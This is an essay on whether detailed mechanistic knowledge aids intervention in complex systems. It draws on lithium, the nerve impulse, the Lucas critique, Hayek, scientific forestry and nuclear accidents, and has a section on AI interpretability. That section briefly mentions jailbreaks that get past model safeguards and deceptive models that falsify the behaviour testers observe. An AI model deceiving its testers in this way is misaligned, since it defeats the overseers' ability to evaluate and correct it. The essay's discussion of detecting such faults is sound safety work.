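# Does Detailed Mechanistic Understanding of Complex Systems Help or Hinder Intervention?

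## What it means to understand a mechanism and to intervene on a system

Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of a system's parts and how they work together to produce its behavior. Doctors, engineers and ecologists have often assumed that the more exactly people know how a system works inside, the better they can repair or steer it. Critics reply that any detailed account of a system with very many interacting parts leaves something out, and that acting on such an account leads to unexpected side effects and unwarranted confidence. The dispute spans philosophy of science, complex systems research and medicine, and researchers have recently begun to test the competing claims on artificial neural networks.

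### A drug that worked before anyone could explain it

Psychiatrists prescribe lithium carbonate, a simple salt, for bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. Its modern use goes back to John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist working in the late 1940s. As Fountoulakis (2025) recounts in *The Rise of a Legend*, Cade suspected that mania came from an excess of some substance in the body, and he injected patients' urine into guinea pigs to look for it. He also wanted to test uric acid, which barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The animals became lethargic. Cade took this for a calming effect, though it was probably early lithium poisoning. He tried lithium on himself and then gave it to ten patients with acute mania. All ten improved, and five went home.

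Nearly every step of the reasoning that led to lithium treatment was wrong. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the underlying theories about uric acid "completely false" and the discovery a comedy of errors. Later studies nonetheless supported the treatment. The Danish physician Mogens Schou published a controlled trial in mania in 1954. In 1967, Schou and Poul Baastrup reported that patients who had relapsed every 8 months on average relapsed only every 60 to 85 months on lithium. Critics attacked this before-and-after comparison with some reason, but a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial followed in 1970.

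After seventy years of laboratory work, researchers still do not agree on lithium's mechanism. Belmaker observes that in each period they found lithium affected whatever biochemical system was then at the frontier of research, from noradrenaline in the 1960s to gene expression around 2000. The most influential theory held that lithium blocks an enzyme and so deprives overactive nerve cells of a substance called inositol. Belmaker's laboratory tested ebselen, a different compound that blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, but ebselen did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests on animals. Lithium may act through "multiple, redundant pathways" rather than a single mechanism.

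Because of this ignorance, doctors have no laboratory test that predicts which patients will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better compound. But making lithium safer did not require knowing what it does in the brain. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade stopped using the drug. Edward Trautner and Charles Noack in Melbourne then began to measure the lithium in patients' blood and adjust the dose. Fountoulakis reports that none of their 100 patients died or suffered serious poisoning. Trautner and Noack relied on structural knowledge, which means knowing which variables affect which others, in what direction and how strongly. In this case, they knew that the dose raises the blood level and that too high a level is poisonous.

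General anaesthesia has a similar history. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* dates its beginning to William Morton's success with ether in 1846, and *Windows to Consciousness* cites a figure from *The Lancet* that more than 300 million patients a year now receive it. Since 1846, the leading theory of how anaesthetics work has moved from fats to proteins to circuits of nerve cells. The drugs differ widely in chemical structure and act on many molecules, yet all produce a reversible loss of consciousness. Zhou (2023) writes in *Neural circuits underlying general anesthetics mediated consciousness changes* that the precise mechanisms are still not completely understood.

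Cases like these show that effective action can come before explanation. They don't show how often it does, because we mostly hear about the wrong guesses that happened to lead to a successful drug. Cade himself later tried salts of rubidium, cerium and strontium, none of which helped anyone.

### Mechanism, intervention, complex system

The word "mechanism" got its current philosophical sense around the turn of the 21st century. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is signaling between two nerve cells. The sending cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, which changes that cell's electrical state.

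A toilet cistern is an example of a mechanism. Its parts are a float, a lever and a valve, and its activities are rising, tilting and closing. Organisation makes these a mechanism. The same parts loose in a bucket weigh as much, but they will not stop the water at the right height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) likewise distinguishes properties that are simple sums over the parts from things the parts can do only in combination.

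For Machamer and colleagues, a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, someone must be able to name the activity behind each arrow. By that standard, the description of how lithium treats mania is incomplete, because we know that the salt enters the blood and that the mania subsides, but not which activities connect the two. Later philosophers loosened the definition to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly, but they still define a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Which parts belong to the mechanism depends on the phenomenon. People can also choose their level of description, meaning how fine or coarse the variables are. A plumber, for example, thinks about floats and valves and gains nothing from considering the molecules in the brass.

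An intervention is a change imposed on one variable from outside, so that any change in the outcome comes through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which discusses the accounts of the philosopher James Woodward (2003) and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, calls such a change "surgical". In the standard example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. A low needle is therefore evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. In Pearl's notation, where do() marks an intervention, P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm).

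An intervention can fail to be surgical in more than one way. Suppose the person who sets a barometer's needle first checks the real air pressure and sets the needle to match. The needle and the storm then stay correlated, although neither causes the other. Or suppose a doctor gives a patient a useless drug, and the patient recovers because of the doctor's attention. Random assignment guards against the first error and a placebo against the second. Schou's 1954 trial used a coin toss and a placebo for at least some of its patients.

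Such a trial intervenes on the variable "takes lithium" without examining what happens between the pill and the recovery. It therefore provides black-box evidence, which compares only inputs and outputs. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) contrasts this with mechanistic reasoning, defined as inference about a treatment's effect from "alleged knowledge" of the relevant mechanisms. The word "alleged" means the definition includes reasoning from mistaken beliefs about mechanisms, such as Cade's about uric acid.

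A complex system has many interacting parts, with feedback and redundancy, and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from the parts one by one. Feedback means that an effect acts back on its own cause. In a house with a thermostat, an open window may barely alter the indoor temperature, because the boiler burns more fuel to make up the loss. An observer who recorded only windows and temperatures would conclude that opening windows has no effect on temperature. City traffic shows redundancy. When the council closes one of several parallel streets, drivers take the next one and journey times hardly change, even if the closed street had carried thousands of cars a day. Traffic is also nonlinear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes. A road absorbs extra cars with little delay until it nears capacity, and then a few more bring it to a halt. In each case, a person could describe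 the single part perfectly and still misjudge the effect of changing it.

### Four things people want from understanding

People who say they understand a system may mean that they can explain it, can forecast it, know how to change it, or only feel sure. A person can have one of these without the others more easily than everyday speech suggests.

Friction between continental plates explains the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody could have moved the plates, and the explanation is not enough to predict the date of the next earthquake. The pull of the moon explains the tides and also allows forecasts years ahead. A harbour master can use tide tables to time a sailing but cannot lower the tide. A sailor who has never heard of air pressure can use a barometer to forecast the weather, though the barometer neither explains the weather nor gives any control over it.

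Doctors know how to use lithium but can say little about how it works. Trials support predictions about patients on average, but nobody can tell in advance whether a particular patient will respond.

Confidence is the easiest of the four to get. In the nineteenth century Alfred Garrod, a prominent British physician, placed a finger bone with a gouty deposit in a solution of lithium carbonate, and within several days the deposit was gone. Garrod and others came to believe that excess uric acid caused headaches, diabetes and mental illness as well as gout, and by the end of the century influential physicians across Europe and the United States were recommending lithium for all of them. Lithium did dissolve the deposit in the jar, but later work showed that the dose needed to do this in a living body is toxic. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* traces the same idea from Garrod's treatment of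 gout in 1859 to Cade's guinea pigs, so one false account led to many useless prescriptions and, by luck, a good one.

People can also lack confidence when it would be justified. Aubrey Lewis, who headed the Maudsley, London's leading psychiatric hospital, dismissed lithium treatment as "dangerous nonsense". By Fountoulakis's account, the critics then probably had the stronger argument about method but were wrong about the drug.

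Whether an account is true is therefore a separate question from whether it helps people choose better actions. A true account can be useless because people can't change anything it describes, and people can still be led to the right drug by a false one.

### Why a trained neural network is an unusual test case

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model converts text into numbers, transforms them through layers of calculations that use the weights, and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Training starts with arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them, over enormous quantities of text, to improve the predictions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Engineers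 write the training procedure, but nobody writes the method by which the finished network translates a sentence or adds two numbers.

A researcher who has a neural network's weights can read every one of them, change any of them to arbitrary precision, and repeat an experiment with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this researcher to a physicist who knew every particle in the universe and could move each atom at will. Biologists lack this access, since they can never record every cell of a living brain and no two patients are alike. Yet network researchers still do not understand the system, only each of its parts. Because they can measure and change the network so precisely, they cannot blame their instruments if a well-described intervention fails.

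The comparison has limits. A network with fixed weights does not change while people study it, but a patient or a fishery does, so success with networks might not carry over to them. Outsiders also often have access only to a deployed model's answers, not its internals.

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Much of this research aims to make AI safer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

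Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its results to a shared list of running totals. The final prediction therefore combines many separate contributions, and it is natural to ask what each component contributed.

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that stands for something, such as a topic or a tone. Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

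A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates these. It approximates the activations h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, where nearly all the entries of z are zero. In its basic form, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. Researchers or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A clear label does not guarantee that the network uses the feature, and Barez and colleagues caution that many features may play no causal part.

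A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In the best-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) work together to continue a repeated pattern. If "Mr Okafor" has appeared once in the text, the model will tend to predict "Okafor" after the next "Mr".

Localisation means finding which components are responsible for a behaviour or a stored fact, usually by altering activations and observing the output. This is difficult because transformers can hold the same information in many places, and a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

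Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers usually take the average activations on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of the unwanted one. They then add the difference v to the model's activations h with some strength α, which gives h + αv. If the behaviour shifts, v has some influence on it, but the shift alone does not show how the network produces the behaviour. Researchers compare such techniques with a baseline, which is a simpler method, such as prompting or further training, that the technique has to outperform. Barez and colleagues conclude that even a mechanism confirmed by experiments does not automatically bring reliable control. Lithium is the reverse case, an effective treatment whose mechanism is not well understood.

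### Four positions

Supporters of the mechanism-first view think people can intervene reliably, especially in new circumstances, only when they know how a system's parts produce the outcome. Others think detail misleads, because a fine-grained account of a complex system is always partial and acting on it risks side effects and false confidence. A third group wants only the structural knowledge that a particular intervention requires. Supporters of the trials-first position, which is associated with evidence-based medicine, give black-box evidence more weight than mechanistic reasoning, whose failures include bloodletting, as Howick and colleagues note.

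## The case that knowing the mechanism makes intervention possible

Supporters of the mechanism-first view begin with what it means to explain something. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward (2000) proposed that a relationship explains something if people could in principle use it "for manipulation and control". Many philosophers had held that people explain an event by showing that it follows from a law of nature. Woodward found this unsatisfactory because biologists and economists explain a great deal but have hardly any laws without exceptions.

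On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a good explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, so it is also a guide to action. For example, a good explanation of why a tomato plant is 80 centimetres tall covers how tall it would have been with less water or more fertiliser, and a gardener who knows that also knows how to grow a taller plant.

Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the supposed cause. The link between watering a plant and its height meets this test, but the link between a barometer's needle and storms does not. Invariance also comes in degrees. Extra water may make a plant taller only until there is enough to rot the roots, but the relationship still explains the plant's height when it gets less water than that.

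The intervention need only be possible in principle. The moon's pull explains the tides because the tides would change if someone moved the moon, even though nobody can. Woodward's argument also leaves open how much detail an explanation needs. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that coarse variables meet Woodward's condition just as well as fine-grained physical ones. For example, the litres of water a plant receives are as good a cause of its height as the passage of water molecules through its root. Showing that people should also know the parts requires a further argument.

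### The nerve impulse

Carl Craver, one of the three philosophers behind the definition of mechanism in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, supplies that argument from the history of neuroscience. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, discusses the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. An impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which happens when the membrane lets sodium and potassium ions through. Working on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current as

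I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_L(V − V_L)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium, sodium and all remaining ions. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance to those ions, and the bracket after it gives the voltage driving them across. n, m and h change with voltage and time, and they determine how far the membrane opens to potassium and sodium. Hodgkin and Huxley derived the impulse's shape, speed and threshold from this equation, and they won a Nobel Prize for the work.

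Yet they denied that they had explained the impulse. They called their equations an "empirical description" of the membrane's changing permeability and thought that quite different equations would probably have predicted its behaviour equally well. They pictured three particles that must move to let sodium through and a fourth that can block it, which is why the equations contain the term m³h. But they insisted that the success of the equations was no evidence for the particles. The equations describe how permeability changes with voltage but not what in the membrane changes it, so a reader can't tell from them what to block, cut or replace.

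In the following decades Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others argued that ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. The idea met resistance, and Hille recalled that prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Once biochemists had isolated the channels and worked out their structure, researchers could see where to intervene. The poison tetrodotoxin stops the nerve impulse by blocking the sodium channel. A ball on a protein chain plugs the same channel shortly after it opens, so cutting the chain would prevent this.

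Craver argues that a model which merely fits the data summarises how a system behaves under conditions already observed. Someone who knows the mechanism also knows why the relationships hold, and therefore when they will stop holding. As indirect evidence, Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the tube's floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept using the farther end. They had apparently learned a rule that worked without learning what the trap did.

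The chimpanzee example is good evidence that having some idea of the mechanism helps, but weak evidence that a detailed understanding does. The nerve impulse example also doesn't cleanly separate a model that helps people intervene from one that doesn't, because Craver accepts that neuroscientists can use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to predict how the current will change under various experimental interventions. And dentists had been numbing nerves with procaine, which blocks sodium channels, for decades before anyone knew the channels existed. Knowing about the channels gave people more ways to intervene and better reasons to expect a given intervention to work.

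### When people respond to the policy

The Phillips curve is a well-known example in economics of a correlation that became unreliable once governments tried to use it. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study of nearly a century of British records, which showed that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson, Robert Solow and others took such findings to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Economists built the curve into the large statistical models they used for forecasting, then used the same models to compare policies.

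In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that econometric models forecast well over the short term but argued that this was no reason to trust them about policy. Economists had estimated how the economy responded to past events and assumed it would respond the same way under a new policy. But those responses are the decisions of people, who choose how much to work, save and produce partly according to what they expect. If the government changes its policy and people notice, their expectations and decisions change, so the old estimates no longer describe how the economy responds.

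Lucas worked this through for inflation. Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread rise. If people want more bread, it pays to bake more. If all prices are rising together, it does not, because flour and rent will soon cost more too. The baker cannot tell which is happening and assumes it is a bit of both. When all sellers are in this position, total output is

y = θβ(p − pᵉ) + y*

where y* is normal output, p is the general price level, pᵉ is the level that people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own good has become relatively dearer. (Output and prices are in logarithms, so differences are roughly percentages.) The fraction θ is the share of a surprise price rise that sellers put down to their own market. It equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people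 expected.

Suppose θ = ½, β = 1 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year when inflation turns out to be 4%, output is 1% above normal and firms need more workers. In a year with no inflation, output is 1% below normal. An economist who studies many such years will find a solid relationship between the two, with each extra point of inflation accompanied by half a point of output. A government that relies on this relationship may decide to run 4% inflation every year. People then come to expect 4%, the gap between p and pᵉ averages zero, and output returns to normal, leaving the country with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

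The policy still fails if the government surprises people more often. If it makes prices so erratic that σ² quadruples, θ falls from ½ to ⅕, because sellers learn to attribute most price rises to general inflation. The correlation was real, and forecasts based on it would have stayed accurate if the government had not changed its policy. To foresee that the correlation would break down, an economist had to know that it came from sellers' confusion about prices.

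Knowing what produces a response can also change its estimated size. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated how much a tax credit for new equipment would raise investment, assuming firms would regard the credit as permanent. Firms that expect a credit to disappear hurry to use it. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He found that introducing it would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the figure somewhat.

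Later economists looked for the predicted shifts in historical data. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British records from 1857 to 1987 and American records from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable changes in the equations for wages when the pattern of inflation changed. The two largest changes coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

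Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, studied a sharper break, the US Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in October 1979. The change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve at least until 1982, although it substantially affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. So people do adjust, but an official in 1979 could not have deduced from Lucas's argument how soon wages would respond. Lucas had warned that economists cannot predict how people will adapt to policies that the government never explains to them. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

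The Lucas critique is a strong argument against choosing policies from correlations alone, but a weaker one for any particular model of the causes. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Lucas Critique*, economists responded by building models from the decisions of people who plan ahead and form rational expectations. If such a model misdescribes how people form expectations, its forecasts can fail under a new policy, as Phillips curve forecasts did.

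### New conditions, repairs and dangerous trials

People sometimes have to act under conditions that nobody has tested, as when a government introduces a new economic policy. Before 1969 no one had landed people on the Moon, so engineers had no earlier crewed landings to study. They calculated the descent from mechanics and tested the engines and landing gear separately. Doctors face a milder version of the problem when a patient differs from everyone in the relevant trials. In such cases people need a reason to expect an earlier result to happen again, and knowing what produced that result may provide one.

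Knowing the mechanism also helps with repair, since a person who knows only what a working machine does has little idea which part to change when it stops. Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) makes this point by criticising his own field. He studied how cells kill themselves, a subject on which biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and he had come to suspect that the more facts they gathered, the less they understood. To find out why, he imagined them trying to fix his wife's broken transistor radio, which had about a hundred components.

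Lazebnik's biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that the radio needs its long metal aerial and names this the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without the aerial but need a graphite object instead, and the laboratories argue until someone discovers the switch that determines which part matters. The biologists eventually list every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. If a part has burnt out, this list is enough, because they can see that the part is black where working radios have a red one, and replace it. If several parts are out of tune, they cannot repair the radio, since a mistuned part looks normal and has all the right connections.

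A repairman could fix either fault. Lazebnik attributed the difference to engineers' standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the capacitance of each capacitor and leaves out its colour, and a trained reader can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. His essay is therefore an argument for mechanistic knowledge, but not for merely collecting facts about parts. The biologists' catalogue is long and accurate but lacks the quantities they would need to work out how the parts behave together.

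Lazebnik's radio example is still a thought experiment about a machine that people designed, and cells have no design diagram. Lazebnik replied that cells may seem hopelessly complex mainly because biologists lack the tools to describe them formally, much as his radio would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer. He admits in a caption that the radio was still broken, partly because he had lost its diagram.

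Some systems are also too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. The operators of a nuclear power station cannot switch off the cooling to find out how long the reactor survives without it, so they have to reason from what they know of its parts. They can justify this even if they doubt that such reasoning is very reliable, as long as they think the alternative is worse.

### The argument applied to AI

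People who want to understand how AI models work internally appeal to all of these situations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that most tools for explaining AI answer narrow questions, such as which parts of an image counted most towards one classification. Users will give a model inputs that nobody tested, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, and to work out how its components function together. They expect this to bring better predictions and, through "surgical interventions", more control.

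Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this weakness. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine the same weakness in an airport weapons scanner. The example is persuasive, but the researchers had understood one feature of CLIP, not the organisation of the whole system, and they would still need a way to prevent the errors they could now predict.

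In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody can see why a model does what it does. Testers discover "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only by trying them, but someone who could look inside the model might be able to block them systematically. Deception is even harder to test for, because a deceptive model would falsify the behaviour that testers observe. Amodei compares testing for it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

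He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of faults, so that developers could treat a model and scan it again, as a doctor might with a patient. In April 2025 he expected such a tool within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He acknowledged that "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value." Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% at best.

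In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal opinion, defends the goal of complete understanding, which some colleagues were giving up. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once.

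Gao also argues that repairs are more likely to last when people understand why they work. Software fixed by changing settings until it works may stop working just as mysteriously. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to see which changes would break it. Future models will probably differ a great deal from today's, so this knowledge matters more for the next intervention than for the current one.

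Gao says that researchers are nowhere near this goal and that full understanding "might not even be possible." In the strictest tests, researchers replace everything in a model that their explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests that Gao and colleagues can devise. Researchers have made progress on weaker tests. In 2022 they needed more than two dozen attention heads to describe the circuit for one simple behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components, though in new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret.

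### From a complete account to a partial one

A reader who replied to Gao objected that a person cannot be certain of the answer to even one question about a network, because they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network makes that answer wrong. That requires knowing the whole network, which is more than a person can hold in mind. The objection also applies outside AI. The arguments for mechanistic knowledge are all most convincing when the account of the mechanism is complete and correct. Someone who knows every route by which a change can affect an outcome can work out what the change will do, but knowing half of the routes does not necessarily let them work out half of the effect.

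Suppose each dose of fertiliser feeds the tomato plant and adds 2 centimetres to its height, but also feeds the weeds, whose shade reduces its height by 3. The full effect of a dose is to make the plant 1 centimetre shorter. A gardener who understands perfectly how tomatoes take up nutrients, but has never thought about weeds, will add fertiliser and get shorter plants, even though everything the gardener believes is true. Studying the roots in more detail would not help, because the missing knowledge is about the weeds. A neighbour who knows no botany but has compared a fertilised bed with an unfertilised one would give better advice.

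Defenders can fairly answer that this gardener needs to know more about the mechanism, and that a full account has never been the realistic alternative in any science. Craver agrees that an ideally complete description would be "unwieldy for the purposes of prediction and control", and notes that scientists usually drop details that are irrelevant in the conditions where they will use a model. That is sensible in familiar conditions, where experience shows what is safe to ignore, but nobody can be sure which details have become relevant in new conditions, where mechanistic knowledge is supposed to be most valuable.

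How useful a partial account is also depends on the system. Woodward's 2002 definition of mechanism, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the rule governing each part can change independently of the rules governing the others. If a system meets this condition, a repairer can replace one part and rely on the rest to work as before. Most philosophers now use a looser definition without this requirement, so a person can know a mechanism in the current sense and still be unable to change one part without altering how the others behave.

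Partial knowledge has nevertheless led to real improvements. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists several from machine learning. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was using, and used it to find a classifier that was then among the best. Other researchers used their knowledge of attention heads that continue repeated patterns to design better versions of another type of language model. None of these researchers understood a whole network, but they could immediately measure whether a new design performed better, so a wrong idea would have wasted little more than time. People who must act without a trial, because the conditions are new or a failure would be a disaster, have no such check on what their understanding leaves out.

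## The case that detail misleads in complex systems

The gardener who understood tomato roots but not weeds was missing one fact. Some critics of the mechanism-first view think that people dealing with an economy, a forest or a nuclear power station are always missing many such facts, and that mastering some of the detail leads them to forget this.

### Patterns but not particulars

Hayek (1974) gave his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, while inflation was accelerating, and told his fellow economists that they had "made a mess of things". They had found a correlation between total spending and employment and concluded that a government could keep everyone in work by keeping spending high. Hayek believed that lasting unemployment arose because workers and materials were in the wrong industries for what people wanted to buy. Nobody had figures for that mismatch, so economists acted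 on total spending, which they could measure.

*The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an essay Hayek published in 1964, had already addressed the general problem. In the lecture he explained it with Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a gas, but its complexity is unorganised, so averages such as temperature are enough to predict its pressure. In a market, which has organised complexity, the outcome also depends on how the elements connect, and averages lose that information. Predicting a particular event in a market would require full information about every element.

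Hayek used the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find all that out. A spectator who knows the rules can still tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called this a pattern prediction. It is still scientific because it can turn out to be false. For example, an economist can predict that a legal cap on the price of bread below the cost of baking it will cause shortages, but not which bakery will run out first.

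Hayek thought the obstacle was collecting the facts, not writing the theory. Economists already had equations for all the prices in a market, and a computer could solve them if anyone could supply the missing numbers. But the facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows only their own circumstances. Hayek therefore wanted policymakers to work like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every part of the result.

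Lucas attacked much the same policies two years later and concluded that economists needed a deeper account of causes, whereas Hayek wanted them to attempt less. Hayek also admitted that nobody could test his own explanation of unemployment statistically, so the lecture is a better reason to doubt other economists' confidence than to share his. His argument is much weaker where people can collect the facts, as they can with the weights of a neural network.

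### A forest planted to match the tables

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes planners who collected only one kind of fact. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood. Foresters had been dividing each forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow and cutting one plot a year, but the yields were uneven. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried to measure the forest instead. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put a nail in every tree they passed. They then subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to find how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. A forester could use the resulting tables to estimate the timber and revenue of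 a whole forest from an office.

The foresters then made real forests resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted straight rows of conifers of the same age, often only Norway spruce. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest had provided, but the first generation of spruce was a great commercial success. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, and foresters in France, the United States and British India adopted German methods. A generation of trees could take eighty years to mature, so the success lasted a long time.

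The second generation of trees grew less well than the first. A forestry expert quoted by Scott put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott's explanation is that the first trees had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest, and that clearing dead wood and underbrush had stopped the soil from being renewed. Trees of one age and species were also vulnerable to storms and to insects that specialise in that species. Foresters tried to replace what they had removed. They put up boxes for birds that used to nest in hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after transplanted ant colonies.

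Later records make the decline look less simple. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) found that spruce and beech stands on the oldest experimental plots in Central Europe were adding volume 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960. They did not compare successive generations of spruce, so Scott's figure may still be right, but spruce forests did not keep declining everywhere. According to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025), Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022, when climate change caused major changes in the forests. That fits Scott's view that such forests are fragile. But stocks of pine, the other favourite of the scientific foresters, rose over the same years, so planting a single species cannot be the whole explanation.

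The foresters' tables gave the volume of wood precisely but left out soil, fungi and insects, so their mistake was not an excess of detail. Scott accepts that nearly all analysis requires some simplification, but he objects to people who mistake a simplification for the whole and then rebuild the world to fit it. Foresters who knew more about how a forest works would have done better, so a supporter of the mechanism-first view could use the story to argue for ecology. Scott would answer that some of these processes are still not fully understood, so nobody could have told the foresters what to protect. A mixed forest, which he compares to an insurance policy, offers some protection even to an owner who doesn't know which pest or storm is coming.

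According to the introduction to Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, he tried hard to deny any affinity with Hayek, although his cases support Hayek's conclusion about central planning. They do disagree about markets. Hayek thought prices used scattered knowledge better than any planner could. Scott thinks large companies simplify as dangerously as states do, and profits from spruce helped keep foresters from returning to mixed woodland.

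### Safety devices that cause accidents

Engineers know far more about a nuclear power station than foresters knew about soil, because people designed every part of it. Yet after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that accidents in such plants are inevitable. The industry responded with better training, equipment and design. Perrow called these "useful, if minor, steps" in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*.

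Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), blames accidents on interactive complexity and tight coupling, which are properties of the whole plant. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads fast to others. Together they allow several small failures to combine and get out of control before the operators work out what is happening. The usual precautions may make this worse, because every extra alarm or backup is another part. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact, and one more device adds another 1,000. Nearly all of these pairs are harmless, but somebody has to know which are not. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, likewise warned that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes dangerously.

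Engineers installed a piece of zirconium inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966, it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

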